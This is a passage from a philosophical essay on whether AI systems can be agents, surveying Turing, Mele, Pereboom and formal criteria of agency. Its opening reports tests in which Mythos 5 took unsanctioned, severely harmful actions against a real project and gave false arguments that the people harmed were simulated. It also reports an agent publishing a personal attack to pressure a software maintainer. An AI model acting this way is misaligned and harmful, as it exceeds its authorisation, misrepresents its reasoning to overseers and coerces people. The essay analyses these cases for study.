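Researchers can rerun a model from a chosen point in one of these transcripts, much as God replays Alice's decision in van Inwagen's thought experiment. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in the most serious case in AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 started the same unsanctioned action in 83 per cent of the reruns, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. In a separate simulation based on one of Anthropic's own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action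 about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

The 83 per cent figure shows that the text up to that point had not determined what Mythos 5 would do. It does not show that the action had an undetermined origin, because each rerun normally draws new random numbers and so does not restore everything that affected the output, whereas God does restore everything for Alice. The comparison with the other models is more informative. A timer or a user's message could have started any of them, but the comparison suggests that the tendency to take this step came largely from Mythos 5 itself.

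The reruns also show how much can depend on a chance difference. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, which looks like an agent holding back for a good reason. In most of the reruns, however, the model carried on, and Anthropic says the original outcome may have been lucky. Van Inwagen's worry about Alice applies here too, because the model had a reason to stop in every rerun, so that reason alone cannot explain why it stopped in some and not in others.

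Reasons still affected what the models did. When Anthropic added clues that the action was unauthorised, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 stopped only when the text contained unambiguous evidence that it was dealing with the real internet.

The reasons a model gives for an action may not be what caused it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. It also gave invalid arguments that the people were simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies. Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based only on what they said they believed. An investigator who reads the log can therefore see which text came before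 an action, but cannot assume that the reasons in that text explain it.

Unrequested actions also occur outside tests. Anthropic describes how an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The attack was a response to an outside event, the rejection. To tell how much of it originated in the model, we would also need to know what the agent's owner had written in its instructions.

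## Whether artificial systems can be agents

MJ Rathbun's attack raises an old doubt about whether machines can originate anything, since it is unclear how much of the attack came from the model and how much from its owner's instructions. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. In one note, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned against exaggerating the engine's powers, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. On this view, a computer passes on its programmers' ideas much as Locke's billiard ball passes on the motion of the stick.

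### Turing's replies to Lovelace

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He agreed that nothing she knew about the Analytical Engine gave her reason to think it could originate anything, but denied that this settled what machines in general can do. The engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that could think for itself.

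One version of the objection is that machines never do anything new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain that his own original work did not grow out of what his teachers taught him. Another version is that machines never surprise us. Turing replied that they often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought philosophers overlook this kind of surprise because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

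Surprising output is poor evidence that a machine has begun an action, though. Turing had written a small program for a computer in Manchester that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict new outputs from the old ones. The program followed fixed rules, and nobody would call it an agent.

Turing's reply about learning is better. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it, partly by rewards that would make it more likely to repeat what it had just done and punishments that would make it less likely to. The machine would change some of its own rules as it learned, which may seem paradoxical because its rules should already describe everything it will ever do. Turing answered that only the less important rules change, and he compared the permanent ones to the Constitution of the United States.

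Lovelace did not foresee how engineers now train language models. They write a procedure that adjusts billions of weights, which no engineer could have written out by hand. So the models do many things that nobody knew how to order a machine to do. This does not show that they originate anything, because the procedure and the training text both came from outside the models.

Turing also compared minds to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but above a critical size the disturbance grows. If each neutron releases 0.9 new ones on average, one neutron from outside leads to about ten in all, counting itself, and the reaction stops. If each releases 1.1, there will be more than a hundred neutrons by the fiftieth generation, and the number will keep rising. Turing thought that most human minds are below the critical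 size, because an idea given to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few minds respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do the same, though he admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

Language-model agents seem to include both of Turing's kinds, those above the critical size and those below it. When given no task, OpenAI's o3 developed a whole project from the subject of ant colonies, while Mistral Small kept going without having any new ideas. But Turing's comparison with an atomic pile describes what happens after a neutron arrives from outside. A machine above the critical size could turn one remark into a theory and still need somebody to make the remark. The same is true of the people in his comparison, so needing a first idea from outside can't disqualify the machine as an agent without disqualifying them too.

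### Goals that somebody else chose

Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that AI systems are tools and have no agency. He thinks an agent needs an intention of its own, an internal representation of its situation, a possible alternative outcome and a moment of conscious decision. He says AI systems get their intentions from outside and behave deterministically, and that their results vary because developers deliberately built in some randomness. Other critics add that nothing is at stake for an AI system.

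The argument about intentions is incomplete, because human goals also come from outside sources. Evolution made us thirsty when we are short of water, and our parents taught us to keep promises. Anyone who thinks an AI's goals are not its own has to explain which outside sources disqualify a goal and why.

A goal may be a system's own even if somebody gave it that goal on purpose. Parents often teach their children honesty on purpose, and a woman who learned it that way still acts when she returns a lost wallet. A system may also act while serving somebody else, as a nurse certainly does when giving a patient the medicine that a doctor prescribed. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, hold that an action performed on another's behalf is not fully autonomous, because it conforms to the other's mental states. That may be right about autonomy, but it does not show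 that the nurse failed to act.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, separates the question of whether a system is an agent from whether it is delegated or autonomous. In his theory, an agent is "delegated" if someone has authorized it to act on their behalf and can revoke the authorization. Otherwise it is autonomous, even if its maker gave it all its goals.

### Manipulated people

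Philosophers have used stories of manipulation to test ideas about values that come from outside a person. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the American philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann works very hard because, over many years, she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and she approves of her new values when she reflects on them. Mele thinks Ann governs herself in this part of her life and Beth does not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her values.

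This is a plausible reason for denying that a goal is someone's own, but it does not fit a newly trained model. There was no earlier agent whose judgement the training could bypass, so the model is more like a newborn than like Beth. Retraining a model that could already assess its own goals would be closer to Beth's case.

Derk Pereboom, another American philosopher, describes a series of cases in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). In each one, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons after thinking it over:

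1. Neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment with a device.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and have left him alone since.
3. His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing, in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. Michael McKenna, who argues that responsibility is compatible with determinism, replies that if ordinary people can be responsible in a determined world, and the cases do not differ in any way that matters, then Plum may be responsible even in the first.

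Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) describes a case closer to engineering. A goddess assembles a fertilized human egg atom by atom, because she has worked out that the man who grows from it will perform a particular action thirty years later. If he is not free, and his origin makes no important difference, then nobody in a determined world is free. Mele does not commit himself to this conclusion. AI developers also choose what to make, but they know far less than the goddess about what it will do.

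Both arguments are about freedom and responsibility. Even if Plum is not to blame for killing White, the killing is still his action in at least the last three cases. Some critics doubt that he acts in the first case, where the neuroscientists control each step, as the boy with the strings controls Frankfurt's spider. This suggests that an outside source disqualifies a system as an agent by controlling its behaviour as it happens, but not merely by supplying its goal beforehand. If a man secretly typed all of a chatbot's replies, he would be the agent, not the chatbot. A trained model that nobody is currently steering is more like Plum in the second case, which removes one reason for denying that it is an agent but does not show that it is one.

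### Randomness, consciousness and stakes

Determinism counts against AI agency only if an action needs an undetermined origin, and in that case it may count against human agency too. The fact that developers deliberately put randomness into an AI system also makes little difference, since natural randomness would give the system no more control.

Researchers can test Rehak's claim that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that fit the new position. So at least one language model represented its situation,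 though only in a board game.

Representing a board is very different from making a conscious decision. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, point out that philosophers still disagree about whether agency requires consciousness. Someone who thinks it does can reasonably refuse to call any present AI system an agent until there is evidence that it is conscious. But this objection is much more specific than saying that the system is a machine or that somebody built it.

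The objection about stakes resembles the biological view that a bacterium has norms because it keeps itself in existence. A language-model agent does not keep itself in existence. If it books the wrong flight, its user suffers the consequences, while the model's weights do not change. Engineers could build a robot that had to find its own electricity or stop working, but it is not obvious that stopping would matter to the robot. If having something at stake requires feeling, the objection is the same as the one about consciousness. If feeling is not required, such a robot may already have something at stake.

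Rehak also worries that calling AI systems agents diverts attention from the companies that build and use them. This is a good reason to be careful with the word. But a company can be responsible for what its employees do even though the employees themselves act.

### Agency by degrees

Many defenders of artificial agency think that it comes in degrees. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders proposed three conditions for agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) summarises them: an agent affects its environment and responds to it (interactivity), works without direct outside control (autonomy), and learns from past interactions (adaptability).

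A simple thermostat that switches on the heating below 20 °C meets the first condition and arguably the second, but it never learns. One that learns when the household gets up might meet all three, though many people will find that too generous. A language-model agent is harder to classify. Its weights do not change while people use it, but it may save notes about its mistakes and read them the next day. Whether this counts as learning depends on whether we include the notes in the system. Floridi and Sanders accept this dependence. They think a thing is an agent only at a given "level of abstraction", meaning a choice of which features to consider.

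In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), Patrick Butlin defends a narrower claim, that reinforcement learning systems can have a minimal form of agency. Such a system tries out actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, much as Turing had proposed. Butlin argues that this can amount to agency, roughly because the system learns to produce outputs that lead to good results over a series of interactions. He thinks some of these systems can also act for reasons, because they use a model of their surroundings to compare what would follow from different actions. Wissuchek and Zschech remark that humans still set the goals in reinforcement learning, but as with Plum, this does not show that the system does nothing.

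A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it no practice in bringing about results. Developers then often train it with reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing programs. If Butlin is right, this second stage matters much more than the first to whether the model is an agent.

Leonard Dung describes a system's agency with a profile instead of a single score. According to Ranisch and Salloch, his profile covers goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, which some authors understand as the ability to act for reasons. A thermostat has some autonomy and a little efficacy but does no planning. The hospital patient's assistant can plan and can affect quite a lot through its tools, but it depends on other people's instructions. Using such profiles, two people can agree about what a system does while disagreeing about whether to call it an agent. But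 a good profile does not show that a system begins anything, since an assistant could plan a complicated journey perfectly and still do nothing until somebody asked it to.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Some researchers want a criterion that they can calculate. Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a thing either by its mechanism or by its beliefs and goals. They call a system a "device" when they describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" when they describe it by a goal that it pursues. They then use Bayes' rule to work out which description its behaviour supports:

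P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) P(agent) / [P(path | agent) P(agent) + P(path | device) P(device)]

Suppose a dot on a grid goes round a wall and stops in a corner. An agent trying to reach some square by a short route might have a 1 in 100 chance of taking exactly this path, while a device following some simple rule might have a 1 in 2,500 chance. If the two explanations were equally likely at the start, the path raises the probability that the dot is an agent from 50 to 96 per cent.

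The rule "on below 20 °C, off above it" predicts a thermostat's behaviour as well as "it is trying to keep the room at 20 °C" does, and is just as simple, so describing the thermostat as an agent gains nothing. No short rule predicts how a language model will repair a program, but "it is trying to make the tests pass" predicts a great deal. A complete rule does exist, since the model's weights determine the score of every token, but it is far too long for anyone to use. A high probability that a system is an agent may therefore reflect only which description is more convenient, not how the behaviour starts.

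In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) raise a similar objection to all methods that interpret a system from outside. They say that predicting a system's behavior is different from finding the mechanism that causes it.

### If its actions had different effects

Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give a more causal definition. They say that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. When the temperature falls below 20 °C, an ordinary thermostat will switch the heater on and leave it on as the room gets colder. It does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built it to switch the heater on when the room got too warm. Kenton and colleagues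 therefore conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that designed it* counts as an agent.

They say the same about reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to the effects of actions, but the finished system generally does not, because its rules no longer change. It would be strange if a game-playing program stopped being an agent when its training ended, but this would fit the suspicion that much of the intelligence in a machine's behaviour belongs to whatever produced the machine.

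A language-model agent can adjust better than the thermostat when the effects of its actions change, even with fixed weights, because it can read about the change. If the instructions for its calendar tool said that looking up an entry now deletes it, the model would probably stop requesting lookups. If nothing in the text revealed the change, it would keep requesting them, as would a person with the same information. A bacterium probably could not adjust. If someone altered its motors so that the signal for a run made it tumble, it would have no way to learn the opposite response, although its descendants might evolve it.

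This criterion does not require an agent to start anything. A system that stayed silent until someone gave it an order could easily meet the criterion, as long as it considered the results when carrying out the order.

### Does it depend on how we look?

The thermostat with its designers and the assistant with its notes suggest that whether a system is an agent depends on where we draw its boundary. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), David Abel and colleagues argue that this is always so. They say that before we can judge whether something is an agent, we must decide where it ends, what counts as the source of its actions, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting. For example, the source of the patient's reminder depended on whether the timer was part of the assistant.

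Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if agency depends on the frame of reference, as Abel and colleagues claim, then it is a property of a perspective and not an objective feature of the system. This objection seems too quick, because the speed of a cup on a braking train also depends on the frame but is not a matter of opinion. A more serious problem is that nobody has exact rules for converting agency from one frame to another, as physicists do for speed. Abel and colleagues also need a way to tell reasonable frames from silly ones.

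Kagan and colleagues prefer to look at how a system processes information. They distinguish three classes and think that agency requires the third:

| Class | What the system does | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| I | Passes its input on, perhaps scaled up or down and with some noise | R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t) |
| II | Transforms its input by a fixed rule that may include memory | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t) |
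| III | Transforms its input by a rule that changes with its own activity | As in Class II, but T changes |

I is the input, R the output, α a scaling factor and ε the noise. In Class I, anyone who knows how the system works can recover the input from the output, apart from the noise. Kagan and colleagues put the ordinary on/off thermostat in this class, but it does not fit their description, because "on" indicates only that the room is below 20 °C, not whether it is at 19 or at 5. They also list "bang-bang" thermostats, another name for the on/off kind, as examples of Class II. The thermostat falls short of Class III either way, but the inconsistency shows how hard the classes are to apply.

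Turing's remark about changing rules raises a deeper difficulty, because whether a system's rule has changed can depend on how we describe the system. A dog that has heard a bell before every meal starts to salivate at the bell. We could say that its rule changed from "ignore bells" to "salivate at bells", or that it always followed the rule "salivate at whatever has come before food" and only its memory changed. The dog is in Class III on the first description and Class II on the second. Both kinds of description also fit a language model that reads its own notes. Kagan and colleagues therefore need a frame of their own that fixes in advance what counts as a rule and what counts as memory.

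Wilson and colleagues also require that a system act from beliefs and desires, that its actions follow rationally from a model of the world, and that an observer be able to trace the actions back to these internal states. In a simulated maze with cheese in one place and a shock in another, they compared versions of an agent by their "empowerment", which measures how much an agent's choice of action can affect what it observes next. Empowerment is 2 bits if four actions reliably lead to four different observations, and zero if all four lead to the same one.

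Empowerment measures what a system can do in its situation. Taking away a language model's tools would remove most of its empowerment without changing the model, much as paralysis reduced what Hume's patient could do. The tracing requirement is hard for language models to meet, because the reasons they give may not be the causes of what they do. It is also an odd requirement, since people were agents long before anyone could examine a brain.

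### Two laws in one system

Ohmura and colleagues try to explain how an act starts. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and "agent determinism", in which the agent itself determines what it does. They say that most formal work begins at the first level and tries to move up, while philosophers who discuss free will usually mean the fourth.

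Their starting point is supervenience. One thing supervenes on another if it cannot change unless the other does, as the average temperature of a room cannot change unless its molecules move differently. Suppose that a person's beliefs and desires, X, supervene on her brain activity, x, so that X = b(x). If her next brain state depends on both, we can write

x_next = p(x, X) = p(x, b(x)).

The right-hand side mentions only x. Her desires have dropped out, and her brain activity appears to do all the work.

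To avoid this, Ohmura and colleagues add something that does not supervene on x. This is a list of index numbers, c, which picks out an equation that the higher-level features should satisfy. For example, if X and Y are two neural networks, the list might pick out XY = YX, which means that the order in which they run makes no difference. The system measures how far it is from satisfying the equation and adjusts x to reduce this error, e. In simplified form, it has two laws:

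x_next = p(x, e(x, c))

c_next = P(c, w)

Here w stands for other variables that affect the list. While c stays the same, the system settles into a steady state. When P changes c, the system has a new equation to satisfy and a new error to reduce, so it starts to move again. Ohmura and colleagues say that P plays the role of the "I" that initiates acts. They regard this as a form of agent causation that breaks no physical laws.

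The construction gives the system a start from rest and an internal source, but a heating system could have both. Suppose a thermostat keeps a bedroom at the same temperature as the living room, and at ten each evening a timer makes the bedroom match the hall instead. The rooms' average temperatures supervene on the air molecules. The timer follows its own rule and changes which two rooms should match, and the heating then reduces the new difference. This appears to satisfy the equations, with the timer as the "I".

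Ohmura and colleagues could answer that a real "I" changes its goals in response to experience, as they say in describing the model. But then w has to carry information from the body and the world. A person's thirst would help to change c, and her getting up would again have causes outside the "I". If w carries no such information, the "I" changes its goals regardless of what is happening, like the timer. P must be independent enough to count as a beginning and responsive enough to count as a person, and the equations do not show how it can be both.

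The second law is also less separate than it looks. A brain or computer has to store the list c physically. If we include that storage in our description, a single law covers the whole system, and c depends on earlier physical states like everything else. Ohmura and colleagues have little reason to object, since they accept that physical causes are sufficient for physical events.

Their model provides neither a strict two-way power nor an undetermined origin, because P assigns one next state to each earlier state. They say the model ends the regress of causes, since an outside trigger alone does not determine when an act starts. But each value of c comes from the one before, back to whatever the system started with, so placing the causes inside the system does not end the regress.

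### A minimum for being an agent

Ferreira's paper, which appeared in September 2026, offers a definition for builders of personal assistants. He works for a company, Wyrde AI, and reports no experiments. In his view, a system is an agent only if it has all five of these, at least in part:

- goals or commitments that last over time;
- perception of its situation;
- some appraisal of what matters in that situation;
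- selection of behaviour within limits;
- feedback that can change what it does later.

The thermostat fails because it appraises nothing. Its threshold is fixed and its response is automatic. Although nobody commands it to switch on the heating, Ferreira calls its behaviour "triggered" rather than proactive.

Proactive behaviour, in his sense, happens without a current instruction and only after a commitment has become pressing enough. He writes this second condition as λ > ϑ, where λ is how ready a commitment is to become behaviour and ϑ is a threshold that varies with the circumstances. Suppose the patient's assistant has a commitment to protect her health, and the hospital's email raises λ from 0.2 to 0.8. If the threshold is 0.6 on a quiet evening, the assistant decides whether to remind her. If the threshold is 0.9 because she is giving a speech, the assistant waits.

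Ferreira holds that behaviour can still be proactive when a regular timer tick only starts the appraisal, because the tick does not determine whether or how to act. If the tick directly produces the behaviour, as in an alarm clock, the behaviour is triggered. On this account, the nine o'clock reminder was proactive if the model really weighed the email against a commitment, and triggered if the email's arrival would have produced the reminder whatever the circumstances. The model's makers could test this by changing the circumstances and checking whether the output changed in a sensible way.

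He also distinguishes an assistant that stays silent because it found nothing worth saying from one that found something and chose to wait. The user sees the same empty screen in both cases, but a record of the assistant's appraisals would show the difference. The two people in the waiting room differed in the same way, since only one was resisting her thirst.

Ferreira's minimum definition of agency does not require proactivity, so a system that acts only when told can be an agent. This differs from the view of philosophers who think that agency involves starting one's own actions. The definition suits engineers, who want to know what a system can do once it has a task. It also allows someone to show that a system is an agent in this sense without showing that it begins anything.

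The table applies each criterion to a simple thermostat, a bacterium, the patient's assistant (with its timer and saved notes) and a person. Few of the works discuss all four, so most verdicts come from extending a criterion to cases its source does not discuss.

| Criterion | Does it require beginning, and in which reading? | Thermostat | Bacterium | Language-model agent | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
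| Rehak: own intention and conscious decision | Yes: two-way power | No | No | No | Yes |
| Floridi and Sanders: interactivity, autonomy, adaptability | Yes, weakly: internal source | No, it does not learn | Perhaps, if adjusting to recent conditions is learning | Yes, if its notes count as part of it | Yes |
| Butlin: learning from the results of its outputs | No | No | Probably not | Probably, if reinforcement learning trained it | Yes |
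| Dung: a profile of five dimensions | Partly: autonomy suggests an internal source | Very low | Low, with no planning | High on planning, lower on autonomy | High |
| Orseau and colleagues: a goal explains its behaviour better than a rule | No | No | Unclear | Often | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues: would adapt if its actions had other effects | No | No, unless we include its designers | Probably not, unless we include its evolution | Often, if it can read about the change | Yes |
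| Abel and colleagues: agency relative to a frame | Yes: internal source, relative to the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |
| Kagan and colleagues: rules that change with its activity (necessary only) | No | Fails | May pass | Depends on what counts as a rule | Passes |
| Wilson and colleagues: traceable action from beliefs and desires | Yes: internal source | No | Doubtful | Unclear, because its reasons are hard to trace | Yes |
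| Ohmura and colleagues: a separate law that changes its goals | Yes: start from rest and internal source | No, but a timer that changes its goal may be enough | Probably not | Possibly | Yes, by assumption |
| Ferreira: five elements of agenthood | No; only proactive behaviour needs an internal source | No | Probably not | Yes, if it appraises what matters | Yes |
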